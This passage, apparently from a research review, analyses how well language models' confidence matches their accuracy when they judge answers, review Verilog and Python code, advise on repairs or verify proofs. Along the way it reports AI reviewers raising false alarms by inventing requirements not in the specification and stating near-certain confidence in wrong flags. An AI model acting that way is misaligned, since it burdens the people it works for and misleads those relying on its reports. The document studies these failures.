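The first row is the paper's estimate of the model's "conditional probability". Most of the models didn't expose token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled ten answers and used the share that matched the most common one. Because this estimate measures agreement between samples, the study is weaker evidence against token probabilities than its conclusion suggests.

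Much of the improvement on the harder questions came from the prompt in the last row, which asks for four possible answers with a probability for each. People also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. A critic could similarly list innocent explanations for a suspicious line before rating its confidence in the flag, but this experiment tested only factual answers. Better calibration didn't always mean better ranking. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, asking for one guess and its probability lowered the ECE from 0.256 to 0.234, but the most confident answers were slightly less accurate. For Claude 1 on the same questions, stated confidence had the higher ECE.

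Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models tend to state too much confidence. This is compatible with the result of Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, who asked which score was better. Stated confidence can be better than token probabilities and still be much too high, as GPT-4's 0.350 on TruthfulQA shows. Kadavath and colleagues got their good result with different models, mostly without feedback training, and with prompts that included examples. They also found that models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated at first, although adjusting a single number, the temperature, fixed much of this on several tests.

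### Fourteen models as judges

Tian, Han and colleagues returned to the comparison with newer models and a task closer to reviewing. They gave 14 models the 350 pairs of answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The confidence scores therefore belong to verdicts, not to flags. For eight models, the paper gives results for all three scores. The ECEs here are in percentage points:

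| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7 | 42.6 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.2 | 50.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.4 | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 57.0 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 74.2 | 64.6 | 68.9 |

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability for six of the eight models, which supports the 2023 finding with real token probabilities. It also had a lower ECE than sampling agreement for nine of all 14 models. But ECE differs much more between models than between confidence scores. Choosing DeepSeek-R1 over GPT-4o reduces ECE far more than any change in how GPT-4o reports its confidence.

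Stated confidence was the better of the two scores, but for 12 of the 14 models its Brier score was higher (worse) than if the judge had given every verdict the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. The exceptions were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Learning each judge's accuracy would require labelled examples, but that is a modest requirement.

Some of the accuracies are hard to interpret because they are below the 50% expected from random guessing. In the stated-confidence test, Mistral Nemo chose correctly in 20% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 42%. The paper doesn't explain this. If the scoring counted unusable replies as wrong, for example, part of the apparent overconfidence would come from the scoring rule.

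The paper also proposes its own measure, the TH-Score, for people who want to accept the most confident verdicts automatically and discard the least confident. Let $c$ be the percentage of verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%, and let $a$ be the accuracy of those verdicts. Then

$$\text{TH-Score} = (e^{a - 0.5} - 1) \times c.$$

GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in this range, and 83.5% of those were correct, so the formula gives $0.397 \times 38 = 15.1$. The paper reports 7.55, and its other values are also about half what the formula gives. A constant factor wouldn't affect the rankings.

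A more serious weakness is that the TH-Score can reward overconfidence, because its formula uses the stated confidence only to decide which verdicts to count. Suppose one judge states 95% for every verdict and is right 75% of the time. It scores 28.4. A second judge states 95% for only 38% of its verdicts, is right on 95% of those, and states moderate confidence for the rest. It scores only 21.6, although its high confidence is accurate.

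As a remedy, Tian, Han and colleagues had another model, the "fuser", read the verdicts, confidence scores and explanations from several judges and then give its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% for that model alone to 86.3%, and the ECE fell from 11.8 to 6.4 points. However, a majority vote among the judges reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8 points, and only four of the twelve fusers tested beat the majority vote on either measure. Reading other judges' explanations helps only if the fuser can tell which are sound. GPT-4o did particularly badly, overruling the majority wrongly on 112 pairs and rightly on 6.

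### Probabilities that bunch near 0 and 1

Token probabilities can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Xie and colleagues tested five open models on seven tasks. For four classification tasks, they used the normalised probability of the chosen label. For maths and trivia questions, the model answered and then replied "Yes" or "No" to whether its answer was correct, as in the experiments of Kadavath and colleagues but without examples. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.75 and 0.81, so the scores were informative, but the average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26.

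Xie and colleagues sorted Qwen3 4B's trivia answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. In each of the top six groups, the average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy rose from 45% in the lowest of the six to 94% in the highest. Higher confidence still went with higher accuracy across these groups, but the differences in confidence were too small to show at three decimal places.

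Bunched scores also make cut-offs hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a chosen level. Raising that level from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. If a critic's scores bunched in this way, a team might see nearly the same flags with a cut-off of 0.60 as with one of 0.05, the two levels that the invented costs for the payment system and the analyst's script would require.

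Further training changed this. Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same material in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce supplied answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model try a question several times and makes the more successful attempts more likely. DPO makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

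| Version of Qwen3 4B | Average accuracy | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the same change in the cut-off increased the share of lookups from 2% to 84%. The training data included right and wrong answers, each with the correct "Yes" or "No", and came from the same seven tasks as the test. The results therefore don't show that the improvement would extend to a new kind of question, still less to a critic's flags.

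### Training that rewards only correctness

Xie and colleagues attribute the bunching to reinforcement learning, and simple arithmetic shows why a reward for correctness could cause it. Suppose a verifier sees many functions that look alike to it, and 70% of them are buggy. It answers "buggy" with probability $p$. Supervised training on the correct labels minimises the average loss

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p),$$

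which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one maximises

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.$$

This keeps rising until $p = 1$. The calibrated verifier earns 0.58 on average, while one that always answers "buggy" earns 0.70. If one answer is correct more than 50% of the time, training pushes its probability toward 1, although in practice training stops early and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

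The argument applies directly to token probabilities. For stated confidence, a reward based only on the verdict gives the model no incentive to state an accurate number, though developers can write rewards that depend on that number too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing earlier work, note that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than admitting doubt. A critic with no penalty for false flags would have a similar incentive to report every suspicion.

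Comparisons of models before and after feedback training give this explanation some support. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that this training generally made the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 reported a similar effect. The temperature adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used to repair calibration also fits the explanation. Changing the temperature moves probabilities toward or away from the extremes without changing which of two verdicts the model prefers, so it would improve calibration if training had exaggerated the model's confidence but left its judgment intact.

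The experiment by Xie and colleagues is weaker evidence than their summary implies. Their abstract states that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but both lowered the average ECE, and GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which brings a model that is always nearly certain closer to calibration. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more of it did not eliminate overconfidence, but can't show that it caused the overconfidence. The DPO result is also limited because the rejected answers to maths and trivia questions were empty strings, so on those questions the model learned to prefer an answer to a blank, rather than a good answer to a plausible bad one.

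Some finished models bunch less badly. With no extra training, GLM-4 9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification tasks, but 0.315 when it judged its own trivia answers. Whatever the cause, the size of the effect depends on the model and the question.

### Circuits behind stated confidence

A reward can explain why a model might become overconfident, but not how the model produces the inflated number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce it. They tested two instruction-tuned models with about three billion parameters, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 99.

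For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues edited the transcript so the model appeared to have given the right one, then asked the model for its confidence again. They measured the model's internal preference for high numbers over low ones just before it wrote the rating. In many cases, inserting the right answer sharply reduced this preference. They selected those cases and traced which connections inside the network carried the change.

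Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated between 74% and 79% of the preference for high numbers. The main components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. Weakening the signal from ten of these components reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, from 0.570 to 0.020. A similar intervention in a model with seven billion parameters reduced ECE from 0.647 to 0.068.

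Zhao and colleagues inserted other answers into Qwen's transcripts to check whether an answer's correctness affected the model's confidence. On their internal scale, the preference for high confidence numbers fell by 8.5 with the right answer, 7.7 with a plausible wrong one and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase. The components therefore respond very little to whether an answer is true. The model may have been more confident in the original answer because it had written that answer itself.

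Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. If this holds for critics, a critic will tend to rate a flag higher in the conversation where it raised the flag than when the flag appears to come from someone else.

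The circuit explains only some of the overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues searched for it in cases where a right answer lowered confidence. When they repeated the search in cases where a right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The two models were also small by current standards. Because both were already instruction-tuned, the experiment can't show whether feedback training created the circuit or strengthened something already there.

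Some of the improvement in calibration probably came from making the scores less informative. For Llama on PopQA, a moderate intervention gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. A slightly stronger one reduced the ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. The questions and answers were the same, so the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition didn't change. Most likely, the stronger intervention removed some of the difference between confidence in right and wrong answers. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the stated scores to the observed frequencies, gave a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons. It is also a simpler way to improve calibration scores, because it adjusts the output without changing the network.

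### Errors that a model repeats every time

Sampling agreement seems to avoid inflated ratings, because it measures how often a model gives the same answer over several runs instead of asking how sure it is. It works if mistakes vary between runs while correct answers stay the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the mistakes that don't vary. They took a model's most likely answer to a factual question and sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called it a self-consistent error.

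Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same mistake, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues tested error detection on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using two sets of questions. One of the methods, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. It separated correct answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, often worse than guessing.

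An AUROC below 0.5 is expected here. Every self-consistent error has full agreement by definition, but some correct answers do not. If 80% of correct answers have full agreement, they tie with the errors and count half, while the other 20% rank below the errors and count zero. The AUROC is then $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. More runs can't fix this, since a model that makes the same mistake 15 times will probably make it again. Averaging token probabilities over several runs has the same weakness, because a false flag that gets a probability of 0.99 in every run also averages 0.99.

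The judges that Tian, Han and colleagues tested seem to have made many such errors. In the voting test, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong answer for 36.9% of pairs. Its Brier score was 0.346, close to the 0.369 it would have received if all ten votes had agreed on every pair, so its votes must have been nearly unanimous on most of the pairs it got wrong.

Tan and colleagues got somewhat better results by asking the model directly and using the probability it assigned to its own answer being true. The AUROC for self-consistent errors was between 0.53 and 0.75, still lower than for inconsistent ones. Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, did better still but were also less accurate on self-consistent errors.

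A different model may be more useful than another run of the same one. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer every time. That figure comes from one pair of models answering factual questions, which have many possible wrong answers. Two critics reading the same unusual but correct line of code have fewer ways to be wrong, so they could well raise the same false flag.

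## Tests on known flaws and on correct work

Researchers need work whose flaws they already know to measure how often a critic raises false flags, or whether two critics raise the same ones. The usual test mixes items that contain a known flaw with items that don't, ideally in pairs written to the same specification. Researchers can then count the flaws a critic misses, the correct items it flags, and the flawed items it flags for a defect that isn't there. The last kind of error is easy to overlook if researchers check only the verdict, because "buggy" is the correct verdict on a buggy program even when the critic's reason is wrong.

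### Hardware designs in matched pairs

Mahmud built such a test from 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Both modules in a pair have the same specification, inputs and outputs, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails them. In 97 pairs, the buggy module is a language model's failed attempt to write the module correctly. In the other 17, an engineer inserted the bug.

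Twelve models reviewed one module at a time, without a simulator, and returned a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason for each. A "buggy" verdict with its reason amounts to one flag with a stated confidence, so this test is closer to a critic's work than the experiments on bare verdicts.

| Model | Missed bugs | False alarms | Both modules right | Calibration gap (points) | Brier score |
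|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 94.7% | −7.4 | 0.028 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% | −7.2 | 0.031 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% | +3.0 | 0.030 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% | +5.3 | 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 87.7% | +2.1 | 0.060 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 84.2% | +2.8 | 0.073 |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 82.5% | −8.8 | 0.105 |
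| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% | +14.5 | 0.156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 57.9% | +20.8 | 0.210 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 45.6% | +19.6 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% | +25.5 | 0.272 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | +32.3 | 0.328 |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, while false alarm rates on correct modules ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the twelve models raised 325 false alarms and missed 59 bugs. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the bugs but judged both modules in a pair correctly only 40% of the time, because it also flagged most of the correct modules.

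Mahmud read the false alarms and found three recurring causes. Some models misapplied a Verilog rule, for example by claiming that a shifted number loses its top bits when the language widens it first. Others added timing or reset-style requirements that aren't in the specification, or flagged legal syntax as an error.

Mahmud also compared the real bugs in 42 of the designs with mechanical ones, each made by changing a single element such as an operator. The twelve models missed the real bugs 28 times out of 504 and the mechanical ones 9 times out of 504. False alarms hardly changed, as one would expect, since the correct modules were the same. A benchmark with mechanically planted bugs can therefore make a critic look more thorough than it is, though this may not apply to the subtler bugs that contractors wrote for CriticGPT.

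### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

The models correctly called a buggy module "buggy" 1,309 times. Mahmud had two of the twelve models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, check the reason given each time. These two saw the specification, both modules and the simulator's output, but not which model had written the reason. A third model settled disagreements. Of the 1,309 reasons, 1,234 (94%) named the real defect, 50 named a defect that does not exist, and most of the rest were too vague to judge. A person checked the 50 and agreed with the models' verdict on 48.

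In one failure, the specification called for logic that changes only on the clock edge, but the module's reset could act at any time. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answered "buggy" but attributed the bug to a legal output declaration and didn't mention the reset. Changing that declaration would have left the bug in place.

The 94% is an average over very different reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro named the real defect in every correct detection, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 47 of 84. The judging models agreed on 93% of the reasons, but when nearly all reasons are good, two judges will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.54. Each judge also rated reasons from its own model family more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points.

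### How the stated confidence compared

The calibration gaps in the table are consistent with mean confidence minus accuracy, though Mahmud doesn't define the measure. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was right on 78.9%, which would make its gap about 21 points. On this reading, the five least accurate models were overconfident by 14 to 32 points, while both versions of Claude Haiku 5.5 and o4-mini were underconfident by 7 to 9.

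Even good reviewers had disappointing Brier scores. Nine of the twelve models would have scored better by giving every verdict the same confidence, equal to their own accuracy, although the difference is negligible for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b did better than this constant. The earlier test of models choosing between two answers had much the same result.

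Models that reason at length have smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy, and Mahmud concludes that they are well calibrated. But these models are also more accurate, and a model that is right 97% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 3 points. Long reasoning also doesn't guarantee useful confidence. o4-mini reasons at length, but its Brier score was 0.105, worse than the 0.084 that a constant confidence would have given it.

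The gap covers all 228 verdicts, including "correct" ones, so it doesn't measure calibration for flags. But the mean confidence over all verdicts, about 98.3% for GPT-5.4, does set a lower limit for its flags. Even if every other verdict had 100% confidence, its 143 flags must have averaged at least 97%. Only 105 of them named a real defect, since 33 were on correct modules and 5 gave a false reason.

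| Model | Flags | Mean confidence of flags | Flags that name the real defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119 | at least 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 143 | at least 97% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 154 | at least 99% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 179 | at least 93% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 131 | at least 97% | 36% |

Llama 3.3 70B would have a precision of 64% if every "buggy" verdict on a buggy module counted as a success. Requiring the model to identify the right defect nearly halves that figure. So a critic's precision can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the critic, at least when the critic is weak.

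### Reasoning before the verdict

In the standard prompt, Mahmud asked models to give a verdict, then their confidence, then the reason. A model that followed this order and had no hidden reasoning therefore gave its verdict and confidence before writing any analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote some analysis first anyway, but Gemma 4 31B called one module correct, then worked through the module's logic in the explanation and concluded that it was buggy. Across the models, fifteen responses contradicted themselves in this way.

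Mahmud then asked for the reason first and told the models to trace the signals step by step. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points for the three models that benefited most, and all 15 contradictions disappeared. Mahmud tested each change separately with two further prompts. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points on average, while asking for a trace after the verdict lowered it by about 1. Both changes together raised it by 13.

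Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and for two of the models it came at a price:

| Model | False alarms | Missed bugs | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% → 19% | 2% → 9% | 0.272 → 0.135 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54% → 18% | 3% → 14% | 0.235 → 0.148 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 16% | 4% → 4% | 0.210 → 0.094 |

With the new prompt, the three models made fewer mistakes and had lower Brier scores, but their confidence still didn't indicate which verdicts were wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 86% of modules, so a constant confidence of 86% would have scored 0.121, better than its actual 0.135. The other two models would also have scored better with a constant confidence equal to their accuracy.

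### Repeated votes and second models

Mahmud also ran each of three models five times on every module, with some randomness, and took each model's majority verdict. This didn't improve accuracy, because all five verdicts were the same on 93% to 94% of modules.

| Model | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 213 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 205 | 9 | 14 |
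| GPT-5.4 | 184 | 28 | 16 |

When all five of GPT-5.4's votes agreed, the verdict was right 87% of the time, so treating unanimity as certainty would be overconfident by 13 points. Its majority verdict was wrong on 38 modules, and the votes were unanimous on 28 of those. Tan and colleagues found the same kind of self-consistent error on factual questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 was wrong on nine modules, and its votes were unanimous on only two of them. Disagreement among votes may therefore help reveal errors for some critics but be nearly useless for others.

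Split votes were more informative, though there were only 43. The majority was right on 20 of them, no better than chance. A team could reasonably send such cases to a simulator or a person.

A second model was a better check than more votes from GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of them. High agreement is expected, since they are the most accurate reviewers in the study, but they also shared only one false alarm, on a module that all twelve models flagged. Mahmud traced it to a conflict between the specification and the reference design, and the models had followed the specification. In this small sample, the two critics shared no false alarm that was clearly their own mistake.

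### Prompts that make reviewers stricter

False alarms are common in ordinary software too. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks. They gave five models one solution at a time and asked whether it met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked a model that answered "no" to explain the problem and then supply corrected code.

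The share of correct solutions that the models rejected on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, was:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |

Asking for an explanation along with the verdict had mixed effects, but asking for a repair as well produced more false alarms than asking for the verdict alone, for every model on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval, the repair prompt reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from four to none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. The ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate fell from 3.7 to 1.4, so a flag from the repair prompt was only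 weak evidence of a bug. A recalibration fitted to one of these two prompts would be badly wrong for the other, even with the same model and code.

All three of Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first, so an explanation can't inform it, but the request for a list of faults or a repair can still influence it. This probably explains why their result seems to conflict with Mahmud's finding that reasoning helps. In Mahmud's experiment, asking for analysis after the verdict also slightly increased the false alarms of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Whether the analysis comes before or after the verdict probably matters more than the length of the answer, although Jin and Chen used only one wording for each prompt and didn't test the reverse order.

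Jin and Chen sorted the 4,190 explanations that accompanied false alarms. Almost half claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often with no input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't state, 13% claimed an error at a boundary value, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. These explanations look like bug reports, so a reader has to check them before dismissing them.

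Many of a critic's claims can be tested by running code. When a model rejected a program and supplied a repair, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the repair behaved identically or failed, they reversed the rejection. This filter cut the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16% but let a few more buggy programs through. These results overstate how well the method would work elsewhere, because it used the benchmark's own tests, which correct solutions pass almost by definition. A programmer with tests that good would hardly need a critic to judge correctness.

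### When a different description counts as a different defect

Jin and Chen also checked whether models that correctly rejected a program identified the right kind of bug. Each buggy program had one of six bug-type labels, such as missing logic or a wrong value, and GPT-4o compared the models' explanations with these labels. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's own explanations matched the bug type in only 59% of its correct rejections, but matched the visible symptom, such as a wrong output, in 98%.

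The 59% and the hardware audit's 94% measure different things, so the lower figure is not necessarily a worse result. One published example is a function that should count the digits of a number but has the loop condition `while n != 12`. The model correctly explained that the loop stops when `n` becomes 12 instead of continuing to 0. This counted as a mismatch because the explanation called the bug missing logic, while the label called it a misused value.

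A programmer could repair the function from that explanation, so the flag is real by the definition used here. Requiring agreement on the flaw's category would count some real flaws as false. Accepting a symptom alone is too lenient, because "this will return the wrong result" is true of nearly every buggy program and doesn't locate the flaw. A useful standard for calibrating confidence in a flag is whether its explanation identifies what has to change.

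### A correct rejection may not lead to a repair

Automated systems often feed a critic's report back to the model that wrote the work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every rejection in such a system. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b from another family, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B then each reviewed all 100 solutions. After a rejection, Flash-Lite had one chance to revise its answer.

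| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejections of wrong answers | Rejections that led to a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 69% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 96% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The model reviewing its own work found the most errors, but it also rejected more than a third of its correct answers. These 18 false rejections did little harm because the model returned the same correct answer in 15 cases. In the other three, it switched to a wrong answer. Final accuracy rose from 52% to 58% with self-review, a difference that chance could explain, and to 64% with review by gpt-oss-20b.

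The last two columns show that the accuracy of a confidence score depends on what the score is meant to predict. If gpt-oss-20b had given each rejection a confidence of 96%, that score would have matched the share of rejected answers that were wrong, but it would have been 53 points higher than the share of revisions that were right. After 12 of the 28 rejections, the original model replaced one wrong answer with another. The study doesn't show how often the critiques named the actual mistake, so the probability that a flagged flaw was real could be anywhere below 96%.

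The title attributes the difference to the reviewer's capability, but the experiment can't establish that. It had only one reviewer of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of using a more capable model from the effect of using an unrelated one. About 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b were unreadable, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. That doesn't explain the model's low false-alarm rate. Even if all 16 unreadable reviews concerned right answers, leaving them out would give one false rejection in 36.

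### Confidence that the next attempt will succeed

In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked critics how confident they were that a repair would succeed. GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote solutions to competitive programming problems, and the system submitted them to Codeforces, a website that runs programs on hidden tests. When a solution failed, a critic saw the code and any details the site gave about the failure. The critic wrote debugging advice, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely the next attempt was to be accepted.

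Tabassum and colleagues converted the ratings to scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and reported the ECE on 200 problems. The last column here shows the lowest ECE possible for any set of ratings with that success rate.

| Solver | Critic | Pieces of advice | Next attempt accepted | ECE | Lowest possible ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 425 | 9.6% | 0.366 | 0.104 |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | 428 | 7.7% | 0.440 | 0.123 |
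| GPT-5 | Codestral | 436 | 7.1% | 0.499 | 0.129 |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 504 | 6.5% | 0.398 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | 509 | 5.3% | 0.457 | 0.147 |
| GPT-4 | Codestral | 518 | 4.6% | 0.530 | 0.154 |

The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean score and success rate, and on this scale the mean score can't be below 0.2, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge 0.2 - \text{success rate}.$$

A critic that knew its advice almost never worked, and answered 1 every time, would still have an ECE between 0.10 and 0.15.

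The choice of scale affects the rest of the ECE too. DeepSeek-R1's ECE of 0.366 with GPT-5 means its mean score was at most 0.462, or an average rating of about 2.3. If the five ratings stood for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the same ratings would give a mean score of about 0.33, and the gap between mean score and success rate would shrink from at most 0.37 to at most 0.23. The prompt describes 1 as "very unlikely" and 5 as "very likely" but doesn't tell the critic which probabilities those words stand for.

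Some overconfidence remains whatever the scale, since even at the highest rating only 30% to 58% of next attempts succeeded. But success rose with the rating, most sharply for DeepSeek-R1, so the ratings contained some information about which advice would work. The three critics ranked in the same order with both solvers.

None of this measures confidence that a flaw is real. In one problem, the program had to list all sums of consecutive numbers in an array. GPT-4's first solution missed many of them, and all three critics correctly identified this. One critic, Llama 3.3 70B, recommended checking every stretch of the array in turn. The next attempt passed the test that the first had failed but ran out of time on a later one. The critic's advice therefore counted as a failure under the scoring rule, although the flaw it reported was real.

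Whether a repair succeeds also depends on which model makes it. DeepSeek-R1's advice led to success 9.6% of the time when GPT-5 made the repair and 6.5% when GPT-4 did. The website had already rejected every program the critics saw, so the probability that the work was faulty was always 100%. The same piece of advice could therefore deserve 100% confidence that the work is faulty, high confidence that the flagged flaw is real, and 10% confidence that the repair will succeed. An ECE of 0.5 for repair success is no reason to expect the same ECE for the other two.

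### Matching reported errors to an expert's

A mathematical proof can't be checked by running tests, so the reference verdict has to come from a person. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians with doctoral-level training examined 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. They read each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. For each flawed proof, they recorded the steps with recoverable errors, the first fatal step, an analysis and suggested corrections.

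Many earlier benchmarks recorded only the first error. Suppose a proof uses the wrong symbol in step 2 and omits a necessary case in step 6. Scoring against a key that lists only step 2 would count a report of the missing case as false, although that is the error that matters. It would also reward a verifier for rejecting the proof because of the symbol. A scorer can correct both scoring errors if the key lists both flaws and marks only the missing case as fatal.

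Kong and colleagues then had a model, gpt-oss-120b, compare each verifier's review with the expert's notes. The model assigned each review one of four levels based on whether the verdict was right, how well the review covered the known errors, and whether its reasoning was sound. This is a form of meta-verification, but it is much easier than checking a new report because the model has the expert's notes. The model's assessments agreed with those of experts 96.7% of the time.

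Taking the reasons into account lowered the scores considerably:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a matching reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

A quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections didn't match the expert's account of the flaw well enough, compared with about 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Claude Opus 4.8 missed far more flawed proofs, but its rejections were stronger evidence of a flaw because it rejected flawed proofs about ten times as often as valid ones, compared with about 3.5 times for GPT-5.5. Ranking verifiers by how many errors they find could give nearly the reverse order of ranking them by how far to trust their rejections.

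These verifiers mostly erred by accepting flawed work, whereas the hardware reviewers mostly erred by flagging correct work. This is probably partly because of how the proofs were selected. Kong and colleagues had a model check candidate proofs several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, which removed most of the obvious errors. A proof is also written to persuade, and a missing step may be harder to notice than a wrong operator. Whatever the cause, the same correction for excessive flagging would not suit both kinds of work.

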